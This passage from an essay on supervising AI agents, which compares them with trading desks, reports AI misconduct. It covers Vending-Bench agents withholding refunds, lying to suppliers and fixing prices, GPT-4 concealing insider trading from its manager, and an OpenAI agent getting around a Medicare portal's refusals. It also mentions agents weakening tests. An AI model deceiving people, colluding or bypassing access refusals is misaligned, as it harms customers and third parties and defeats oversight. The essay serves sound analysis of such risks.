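It is also unclear how much of this trading the agents did. Yu and colleagues closely examined ten projects and found only three that actively traded pooled money. The blockchain records every transaction in a project's account, but not whether a program or a person started it, so even a perfect trading record may reveal nothing about the AI system. Two of the three authors, including Yu, work for the investment firm Pantera Capital, though their findings are unflattering to the industry.

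### When the agent runs a business

An AI agent can also get a profit figure by selling things to people instead of trading in a market. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

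The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reported that the shop lost money in the first phase by selling goods below cost and giving too many discounts. Anyone could see from the balance that the shop was failing.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it could always see what its stock had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, though a human still had to approve its purchases.

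Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, with sales targets to enforce. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item. A supervisor who tracked only discounts would have thought the chief executive a success. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suggests that the two agents shared weaknesses because they ran on the same model.

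The shop's results improved, but its conduct was not always acceptable. An employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions in January. One side would simply pay the other the difference between $0.65 a pound and the January price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

The profit figure would have been a poor warning of the legal problem, which did not depend on the size of the loss. A contract at a fair price is worth roughly nothing on the day someone signs it, and if onions had reached $0.80, the shop would have owed only $60. In another case, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage.

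Anthropic's staff were trying to trick the agent, so these incidents don't show how often it would go wrong with ordinary customers. The agent also made these mistakes because it lacked knowledge or was too accommodating, and none of them explains why profits rose.

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the business, produced more worrying behaviour. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine through months of simulated time. Agents could be erratic in the first version, published in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, but ended its worst run with less than it started with. The second version, from late 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds.

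In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged about $8,000 on the second version, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. The company read the logs and found that the model had promised refunds and then kept the money, and had lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a variant with several competing machines, it had persuaded its rivals to fix prices. It did this in messages that anyone could read, unlike the trading algorithms that learned to compete less.

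Here the conduct an owner would reject did raise the balance, because every unpaid refund added a few dollars. But the refunds were too small to explain most of the improvement. The model also negotiated well and managed its stock competently. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, an instruction a careful owner would not write. It may also have recognised that the customers were simulated.

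An earlier test showed an AI trader hiding profitable misconduct. In 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio and told it that the company was doing badly. The model then received a tip about an unannounced merger. It knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The model's private notes revealed the misconduct, but in a real firm the daily figure would have recorded a successful trade.

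In 2025 Apollo researchers ran the scenario used with GPT-4 on Llama 3.3, a later model from Meta, which also concealed insider trading. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect deception. Across several tests, it caught at least 95% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

Later that year, Apollo and OpenAI tested newer models in 26 scenarios for covert misconduct, such as withholding information from the user. OpenAI's o3 model behaved covertly in about 13% of cases, and special training reduced this to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

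## Tasks whose harm comes late, is spread out or has no price

The AI agents that traded or ran a shop had a balance, which showed when a shop was failing. Most of the work that companies give to general agents produces no such figure. The harm may come long after the work, which makes the signal slow. It may fall in small amounts on many people, which makes it hard to tell from noise. It may also have no price, so nobody can add it up. One mistake can have all three features, but their causes differ.

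### Defects that appear after delivery

Software is the best-documented case of late harm, because developers keep a record of every change. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into the main code. If a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written work. After removing the effect of company-wide changes, He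 and colleagues attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI use.

| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

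The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI-written code had been breaking the product immediately, developers would have reverted more of it within days. He et al. claim no more than this, and they note that their measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code.

A flat revert rate can even hide a rising number of late faults while output is growing. Suppose 2% of changes contain a fault that takes six months to surface, and monthly output doubles in that time. A company that merges 1,000 changes in January will revert 20 of them in July, when it merges 2,000 new ones. The July revert rate is 1%, half the true fault rate. If the faults come from a recurring error by the agent, the company will have merged over 6,000 more of the agent's changes before the first revert.

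The merge rate has a different weakness, because review became lighter over time. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, and much of the remaining human review was approval without comment. A steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when review is lighter. This decline in review isn't limited to one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests with and without AI.

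At the usage level of April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The company may have been clearing old faults faster or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no records linking each fix to the fault it repaired.

Some common measures improve when the same work is divided differently. One is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure, which many software teams watch. Suppose each of 100 changes has a 2% chance of breaking the product. If the team releases them in batches of ten, about 18% of the ten releases fail, an average of 1.8 failures. If it releases them one at a time, only 2% of the releases fail, but that is an average of two failures. The rate has fallen ninefold, yet the product breaks slightly more often. *How AI Changes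 DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation study, therefore advises managers not to treat a falling failure rate as evidence that AI is helping unless failures also become less frequent.

### Following the code for longer

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for 13 months. For each line that an agent or a person added, they looked for any later change that altered or deleted it and classified the purpose of that change. They compared lines within the same project and adjusted for file type.

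Total upkeep was about the same for agents' and people's lines. The estimated rate of later changes was 11% higher for agents' lines, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 45% higher. The reasons for the changes differed. Agents' lines were corrected at a 49% higher rate, and within 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of them, compared with 2.7% of people's lines.

These percentages apply to a growing volume of code. Suppose a team that used to write 1,000 lines a month now merges 2,000 lines from agents. At these rates, bug fixes will change about 80 of the month's lines within six months, compared with 27 before, so the lines needing repair nearly triple when output doubles. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines, so much of that work goes back to the staff whose time the agents were meant to save.

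The 49% estimate is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 5% to 112%, even with 182 projects, so a single company could easily miss a difference of this size in its own records. Some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that leave no trace, which would make the true gap larger. The gap also opened within the first weeks after merging, so lateness only partly explains why company-wide measures can miss it. He and colleagues had checked for extra bug fixes within 7 and 14 days and found none, but they could only match fixes to the same author and project, while Xia and Miller matched them to the same line.

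However, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found fewer bug fixes in agents' code. It compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects, following each for at least six months. The agents' files received 181 bug fixes, compared with 284 for the people's files. In the first month, the agents' files also received about half as many changes of any kind as the people's files.

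Low upkeep is hard to interpret. A file may get few repairs because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because developers avoid code they find hard to understand. Sawada and colleagues raise the last two explanations. They also counted changes per file, so a one-line correction counts the same as a hundred-line one. Xia and Miller's design is better suited to measuring repairs, but neither study can show how many faults remain undiscovered in code that nobody has changed.

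The harm may also appear as slower work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. Further analysis suggested that these increases were slowing the projects down.

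A manager who judged Cursor after one month would have called it a great success. But the projects adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, and most were small. At the company with the 2025 target, which had newer models and unlimited budgets, the gain was still growing after nine months. The early slowdown may reflect those tools and projects more than AI coding in general.

Faults that AI tools introduce into code can stay there for more than nine months. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used automated checkers to find the problems introduced by 302,600 changes that AI tools made in 6,299 projects. Of about 465,000 problems, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those over nine months old, which suggests that developers remove most problems early and leave the rest. Nearly 90% of all the problems were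 "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show that people would have done better.

One of its examples took 42 days to fix. An agent had changed a function in Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, so that it used an undefined variable and would crash whenever it ran. An automated checker can find that error from the code alone the day it is written. The harm came late only because nobody ran the check or acted on its result.

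Other faults naturally appear late. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) found that in C and C++ programs, bugs that surfaced only after release took longer to fix and needed more complex changes than bugs caught earlier. A review article, *Vibe Coding* (2026), warns that a program that passes its tests on the first day can eventually become one that nobody in the organisation can read or repair without AI. This is more a plausible argument than a measured result. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), reports that most studies infer code's maintainability from automated checks and do not follow its later upkeep.

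The person who approves the code may also not be the one held responsible if it fails. *Vibe Coding* cites a survey by the software company CloudBees in which 46% of organisations held the technology chief or head of engineering responsible for production failures caused by AI-written code, and 7% held the developer who had submitted the change responsible. An approver who won't have to answer for a failure has a reason to hurry, as does a trader who collects a bonus before his positions lose money.

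### Harm in pieces too small to report

Harm can also be invisible because each victim loses very little. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a large technology company. The Google researchers followed 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026. Developers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, so AI did slightly better by that measure.

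The extra cost came from running the code. Over the year, computing use by functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times. The AI-written code tended to copy data unnecessarily and to use its own loops where a faster shared routine existed.

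No user would report a function for running 5% slower than it might have. Suppose 6,000 such functions cost $10 million a year to run. The excess would be $500,000 in total but only about $83 per function, too little to justify spending an afternoon on any one of them. Tran and colleagues could detect the slowdown because the company recorded who or what had written each piece of code and how much computing each function used. The comparison is observational, so AI may have received work that would have grown faster anyway.

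This harm at least had a price, which the company paid. Harm from bad advice is harder to track, because the losses fall on users who may never connect them with the advice. OpenAI estimates that 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health care, which it equates to 40 million people a day (The Medical Republic, *ChatGPT Health rolls out in Australia*). The estimate doesn't measure how often the answers are wrong.

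Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the answers are harmful and a new version of the model raises this to 1.1%. If 40 million people a day ask one question each, another 40,000 of them would receive a harmful answer every day. But a person who asked one question a week for a year would get 0.57 harmful answers on average, up from 0.52. She couldn't notice the difference even if she recognised every harmful answer, which many people wouldn't.

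The company could notice it, but by the 5% and 80% standard applied earlier to trading strategies, someone would have to judge about 63,000 randomly chosen answers. The system produces that many in minutes. If a clinician needs five minutes for each, judging them takes about 5,250 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. A trading firm gets the equivalent judgement almost free from the market's closing prices. However, the operator of an advice service can hire more clinicians to finish sooner, whereas the trading manager can only wait for six more years of results.

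Harm is also spread out when many agents share a bias, such as the memecoin agents' preference for tokens named after animals, or when one agent takes a few dollars from each of many customers, as with the unpaid refunds in the simulated vending business.

### Harm that nobody can price

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

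None of this cost OpenAI anything at the time. A measure of whether the agent found the figures it was looking for might even have counted the episode as a success. The Australian government bore the costs, setting up a taskforce and beginning a forensic investigation.

The government had trouble saying how bad the incident was. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The statements are compatible, because Albanese was talking about an AI system ignoring a refusal and Marles about the contents of the files. But there is no common unit for weighing the two, so a supervisor who wanted an automatic stop at a certain level of harm would not know what number to enter.

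The number of people affected is a poor substitute for a price on the harm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) gives this number for earlier Australian data breaches, including 9.5 million customers at the telephone company Optus and 12.9 million people at MediSecure, an electronic prescription service. On OpenAI's account, the count for the Medicare incident is zero. The count does not track financial cost well either. MediSecure's breach eventually pushed the company into administration, a form of insolvency, while much larger companies survived theirs. Like selling insurance against a market crash, weak protection of personal data can go years without causing a firm any loss and then ruin it.

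Damage to trust is even harder to measure, partly because it spreads beyond the firm responsible. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the incident strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Such a law would also bind companies whose agents had done nothing wrong, and the cost to them would not appear in their own records from June.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

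The Medicare breach is one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI companies' own agents entered other organisations' systems. The table gives the longest time the company that ran the agents could have taken to detect each incident, because some of the dates are only those by which it certainly knew.

| Incident | Began | Company knew | Longest possible lag | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
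| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI reviewed records of past agent runs |
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents |
| Three organisations breached during tests (Anthropic) | April | By 30 July | About four months | Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself |

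The Medicare dates come from Information Age's report on government documents released in parliament. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's report on the company's July disclosure. Anthropic may have known well before it spoke publicly, so its true lag could be much shorter than four months.

In the Medicare case, the delay continued after OpenAI knew of the breach. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days after it recorded the incident. It used a public inbox for security tips, and staff read the message almost 36 hours later. The agency therefore learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. Knight Capital's software fault, by comparison, lasted 45 minutes.

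The Hugging Face attack came to light sooner because the victim detected it. The Australian systems did not detect theirs, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Detection by an outside party, such as the victim, resembles the collateral disputes that helped expose JPMorgan's marks, except that a bank's trading partners value the same contracts daily and have money at stake. The owner of an old statistics website has no comparable reason to check for intruders every evening.

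OpenAI found the Medicare access only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. The record of the breach had existed since June, but nobody had a reason to search for it. A trading firm calculates profit and loss from its records every evening, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

These lags may not be typical. The table contains only incidents that a company or a victim discovered and disclosed, so it misses recent incidents with long lags, which nobody has discovered yet. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and companies discover half of them after a week and the other half after a year. Six months after the start, an observer will know of nearly 30 incidents, all with a lag of one week, although the true average is about six months. Publicity may bias the sample the other way, since a breach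 that went unnoticed for months makes a better news story than one that was stopped at once. Three incidents at two companies are too few to show which bias is larger.

### When a general agent's work has a fast signal

Plenty of general agents' work has none of these problems. A coding agent can run a set of automated tests and learn within seconds or minutes whether its change broke anything they cover. *Between the Commits* (2026) recorded this process in a program written entirely by AI. Of 105 occasions on which the AI generated code, 90 produced no test failure. The rest broke down as follows:

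- eight were errors in the tests themselves;
- four were errors in the program;
- three were correct changes for which the AI had not updated existing tests.

Most studies of AI-written code leave out such errors because they start from the version that developers save to the project's history. The 3.8% rate of program errors comes from a single program and includes only errors that the tests could detect. If the AI misunderstood what the program was for, it could write the same mistake into the code and the test.

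At the company that Tran and colleagues studied, AI-written code failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, but developers reverted it less often after release, probably because automated checks and reviewers had already caught many of the worst faults. The remaining burden was heavier review and code that used more computing. As fast checks improve, a larger share of the harm will tend to be in forms that they don't measure, even when the total falls.

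Customer support has a similar mix. If a customer asks where her parcel is, the company can immediately check the agent's answer against the tracking record. A count of closed tickets is available just as quickly but is less reliable, because a ticket can be closed when the customer gives up as well as when her problem is solved. Suppose human staff close 800 of 1,000 tickets, including 20 where the customer gave up, and an AI agent closes 900, including 150 where the customer gave up. The number of closed tickets rises by 100, but the number of solved problems falls from 780 to 750.

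It is therefore more useful to distinguish between tasks than between kinds of agent. A coding agent that repairs a failing test can check the repair within minutes. If the same agent redesigns a customer database, a mistake may not matter until a year later, when someone asks for a record that the new design lost. Trading also includes tasks whose harm comes late, such as selling options that lose money only in a crash.

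A fast signal also has to be one that the agent can't manipulate. An agent asked to make a failing test pass can correct the program or weaken the test. In the simulations in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, hiding defects by weakening tests could increase the number that reached users, even in highly capable teams. The paper recommends requiring human approval before agents change or disable tests, and tracking agents' repairs separately from everyone else's. Banks likewise don't give traders the final say over how their own positions are valued.

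## How much of trading's supervision rests on the figure

Besides calculating a trader's profit every evening, trading firms limit what he may trade, check his orders before sending them, and can usually sell a bad position the next morning. If most of the protection comes from these other arrangements, a company could use similar ones for a general agent and get much of the same benefit without a daily price. The agent's owner has a harder problem if the protection comes mainly from the profit figure.

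### When a signal is worth having

Economists have studied the value of such figures mainly as a question about pay. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers a principal who sees the result of an agent's work but not the effort behind it. The agent dislikes the risk that pay by results makes him bear, but a fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard. The best contract is a compromise that satisfies this condition for nearly every possible result:

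G′(x − s) / U′(s) = λ + μ × (fₐ / f)

Here x is the result in money and s is the agent's share. G′ is the value of one more dollar to the principal, U′ is its value to the agent, and λ and μ are constants that depend on the contract. The last term measures how strongly the result suggests hard work. In it, f is the probability of the result, and fₐ is how much that probability rises with a little more effort. The agent earns a bonus when fₐ/f is positive and takes a pay cut when it is negative.

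Holmstrom then adds a second signal, y, such as a supervisor's report. He proves that it can make both parties better off unless the probabilities split into two parts:

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

When effort, a, appears only in the part without the second signal, y, anyone who already knows the result learns nothing more about effort from y. In every other case the signal has some value, however noisy, provided it costs nothing to collect.

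One of his examples is a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs. The machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't look after. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when it wasn't his. If both parts are equally likely to fail first, knowing which one did doubles the statistical information each breakdown gives about his effort, so she needs half as many breakdowns to judge him equally well.

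A trader's loss on a day when the whole market fell is a similar case. Product control's attribution, the position reports and the record of orders all provide information that the profit figure lacks, so a supervisor who can easily get them should use them all.

Holmstrom points out that the informativeness principle doesn't show how valuable a signal is, which matters when collecting it costs money. Harris and Raviv (1979) find no gain from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because the principal can let him bear the whole outcome. According to Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, the gains from a more precise measure fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens. Holmstrom also had to assume that the agent has a single best response to the contract, and he left open when that holds. Even so, economists generally consider the principle the most robust result in this field,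 according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*.

A trading program earns no wages, so the part about incentives applies only to the people who build it. The statistical part still applies to the program, because a signal can help a supervisor decide whether to stop the program only if it changes the estimated odds that something is wrong.

Holmstrom also considers an arrangement in which the principal investigates only after a sufficiently bad result. This can be worth more than constant checking once the costs of checking are counted. But it depends on the result being reported truthfully. At Allfirst, Rusnak's reported losses stayed within his limit for years, so such a rule would not have prompted an investigation.

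### Effort moves to the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent who has several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws the agent's attention away from the others. Their main example is a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores and spends less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

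Suppose a software developer on a fixed salary willingly spends 20 hours a week writing features and 20 hours checking her work. Her company counts only the feature hours. For every $3 per feature hour the company offers as a bonus, she adds one hour of features and drops half an hour of checking. A bonus of $30 per feature hour therefore takes her to 30 hours of features and 15 of checking. A feature hour is worth $60 to the company.

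| Value of an hour of checking | Gain from 10 more feature hours | Loss from 5 fewer checking hours | Net change for the company, before the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $600 | $250 | +$350 |
| $120 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| $150 | $600 | $750 | −$150 |

The count of features rises by 50% in all three cases, so a manager who watches only the count would call the bonus a success every time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is:

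best bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ describes how much more tiring work on one task makes the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measure is σ². Values of 4, 4 and 2 for C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ fit the developer's behaviour. If the count is exact, the best bonus is $35 in the first row, zero in the second and −$15 in the third, which would mean penalising her for writing features. Noise moves the best bonus closer to zero but can't change its sign.

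In the extreme case, the tasks compete for the same hours and the agent doesn't mind which she does, so any bonus for the measured task draws all her effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best if the other task is indispensable, even when the measure is good and the agent is indifferent to risk. They suggest that this is why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although the completion date is easy to check.

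The model describes a person who gets tired, which a program doesn't. But an agent trained or instructed to raise one number faces a similar trade-off. The simulated vending agent, for example, withheld customers' refunds.

Fast-food chains are a useful comparison because similar shops under the same brand have similar sales records. In the data that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, franchisees, who own their shops, paid the chain at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned shops typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by the shop's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company unless the shop is franchised. The pattern fits their theory without proving it, but it shows that a good sales figure doesn't determine how a firm manages the person running the shop.

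Firms can also restrict what an agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom call constraints "substitutes for performance incentives" and argue that firms use them heavily where performance is hard to assess. They partly explain Anderson's findings about sales forces this way. A company that can't measure a salesperson's results can still forbid its own employees to sell competing products. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from pay to multitasking and the other instruments that firms use.

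### What people learn from fast feedback

A daily result might also teach traders and their managers to recognise trouble. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to establish when experience has this effect. They started from opposite positions. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure of judgements that later results showed to be almost worthless.

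They agreed that intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people need long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it.

Stock picking gives fast feedback but fails the first condition. If public information could predict a share's price, traders would already have used it and the price would reflect it. Kahneman and Klein therefore treat predicting individual shares as close to a "zero-validity" task, in which people who succeed by luck come to believe they are skilled.

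By this account, a trader can see 250 results a year and learn little from them about which shares to buy. He can still learn things that have valid cues, such as how far his own orders move the price or what a broken price feed looks like. The same distinction applies to the manager. It fits the earlier calculations, in which a software fault stood out within hours and a faded strategy took years to detect.

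Some of the work general agents do meets the two conditions better than trading does. A failing software test gives feedback as quickly as a market price, and the failure usually has a definite cause that a developer can find. But fast feedback can mislead when the person judging also influences the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients. An agent allowed to edit its own tests can produce similarly convincing but misleading feedback.

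Expertise also varies within a profession. Auditors can be skilled with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe, and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. So someone who checks trades well may not be good at noticing a dishonest trader.

### How often to look

Seeing results often can make people too cautious. Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, gave students money in each of nine rounds and let them bet any part of it. Each bet had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing the stake, so the average profit was about 17% of the amount bet. One group chose a bet and learned the result every round. The other group chose its bets for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. The first group bet about half of its money, and the second bet about two-thirds.

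The usual explanation is myopic loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains while judging each result separately. Suppose someone feels a loss 1.5 times as strongly as an equal gain and is offered a $1 bet that wins $2.50 a third of the time. Her average gain is $0.83 and her average loss is $0.67, which feels like $1, so she declines. If she judges three such bets together, one win is enough to come out ahead, and the chance of an overall loss falls from 67% to 30%. The average gain is then $1.39 and the average loss feels like $1.33, so she accepts.

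The same arithmetic applies to professional traders. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and normally distributed results loses money on about 47% of days, in 39% of months and in 16% of years. Someone who checks the result every evening sees about 119 losing days a year from a strategy that makes money in most years.

The evidence beyond the laboratory is mixed. For *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016), Larson, List and Metcalfe ran a field experiment with professional traders in their normal work. Traders who received price information infrequently invested 33% more in risky assets than those who received it frequently, and earned 53% more profit. Some of the extra profit came from taking more risk, and a bad market could have reversed it. For *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions* (2021), Iqbal, Islam and colleagues matched retail traders'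 choices in a laboratory with two years of their real trades. Laboratory behaviour helped predict the real trades but did not fully capture them. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2024), Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger note that many studies support the effect, but recent evidence suggests that it occurs only in highly artificial settings.

The effect can persist when participants trade with each other. Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, in *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, found that risky assets sold for significantly higher prices when participants received less frequent feedback and had less freedom to change their holdings. Because the experiment varied both together, it doesn't show how much feedback alone matters. The 1997 experiment has the same limitation.

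A firm can calculate the figure daily without letting people react to it daily. An automatic limit can catch extreme losses while managers judge the strategy once a month. An agent's owner can go further and keep the running result out of the agent's instructions, but these experiments tested people and don't show whether a language model would behave differently.

### When the mark itself causes a loss

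Daily marking can also change the value of what it measures. Under historical cost accounting, a firm keeps an asset on its books at the original price. Regulators began pushing for market values in the late 1990s, and pushed harder after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, according to Chicago Booth's *Accounting Reform*. *Marking-to-Market* (Plantin, Sapra and Shin, 2008) compares the two systems and finds that each can cause bad decisions.

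Suppose ten banks each hold a loan that will pay $100 in several years, and every sale pushes the market price down by $2. If nobody sells, the price stays at $100 and the banks' managers are content to wait. But if a manager expects the other nine to sell, he expects a loan he keeps to be marked at $82 at the end of the quarter, while selling along with them would bring in about $90. A manager whose bonus or capital depends on the mark will sell, and so will the others if they reason the same way. Each bank then loses about $10 on a sound loan.

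Historical cost would remove this reason to sell but create another. A manager could report a gain only by selling, so he might sell a good loan too early.

Plantin, Sapra and Shin conclude that marking to market does the most damage when assets are long-lived, hard to sell and senior, meaning their holders are among the first to be paid. Bank loans have these features. Listed shares are long-lived, but they are easy to sell and last in line for payment. The rules that keep loans to consumers and small firms out of the trading book therefore also exclude from daily marking some of the assets where it could do the most harm.

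The price partly reflects who is selling, as may have happened in August 2007, but the ten banks sell without having reached any loss limit.

### Controls that work without a profit figure

In the eight failures and frauds at trading firms described earlier, the first warning usually came from outsiders, colleagues or other records, and hardly ever from the firm's own daily profit figure. JPMorgan is a partial exception, because its reported losses were growing.

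At Citigroup, automatic blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken basket before any of it could trade, and the size of a position then alerted the trader, so neither step depended on a profit figure.

These cases exaggerate the figure's weakness. They became famous because the ordinary checks failed, and nobody writes an official report about a strategy that lost $200,000, reached its limit and stopped. A fair test would compare firms with the same controls that calculate profit at different intervals, but firms that calculate it daily tend to have the other controls too.

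Consumer lending comes closer to a test, because these loans have no daily price and a borrower may default years after the decision. According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms have nevertheless largely replaced loan officers in approving personal loans, making decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. The software can work without a daily price because it does one narrow task, uses objective data about many similar cases, and eventually receives a clear result for each loan. But a lender can approve many bad loans before the defaults arrive, as American mortgage lenders did before 2008.

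These controls can't replace the profit figure, because only results can show that a strategy has lost its edge, even if they show it slowly. The figure also lets a firm compare unlike strategies and move money between them. But order limits do the most to prevent errors, and separation of duties does the most to prevent fraud. Without that separation, as at Barings and Allfirst, the figure is of little use.

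### Which controls a general agent could have

A company could give a general agent some version of all five arrangements that might make trading easy to supervise.

| Arrangement in trading | Version for a general agent | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow set of possible actions | A support agent that can look up orders, refund up to $50 and pass on everything else | A false statement in a reply |
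| Limits before the trade | Caps on spending, messages and files opened, which separate software enforces | Harm within the caps |
| Positions that the firm can close | Code changes that developers can revert, and e-mails that wait an hour before leaving | Leaked data, or a record deleted without a copy |
| Separation of duties | Logs and tests that the agent can't edit, and a separate checker | Mistakes that the checker shares |
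| Legal liability | An executive who certifies the controls, and an owner who pays for harm | Harm that nobody traces to the agent |

The narrow set of actions probably explains a lot of trading's advantage. An order has only a few fields, such as the security, direction, quantity and price, so software can check every one. Even so, the Citigroup trader entered a correct number in the wrong field. An agent with a web browser and access to a company's files can do far more, and each restriction makes it less useful. But restrictions can firmly limit some kinds of harm. If the support agent can make at most 200 refunds a day, it can't give away more than $10,000 before someone looks.

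Limits on repetition don't require a price. The European rule that switches off an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions would work just as well for an agent sending e-mails or deleting files. The agent must not be able to get around the limit, as OpenAI's agent got around the Medicare portal's refusal of its requests. Someone also has to test the limit, since a mix-up of units left AllPath's cap on a position with no effect.

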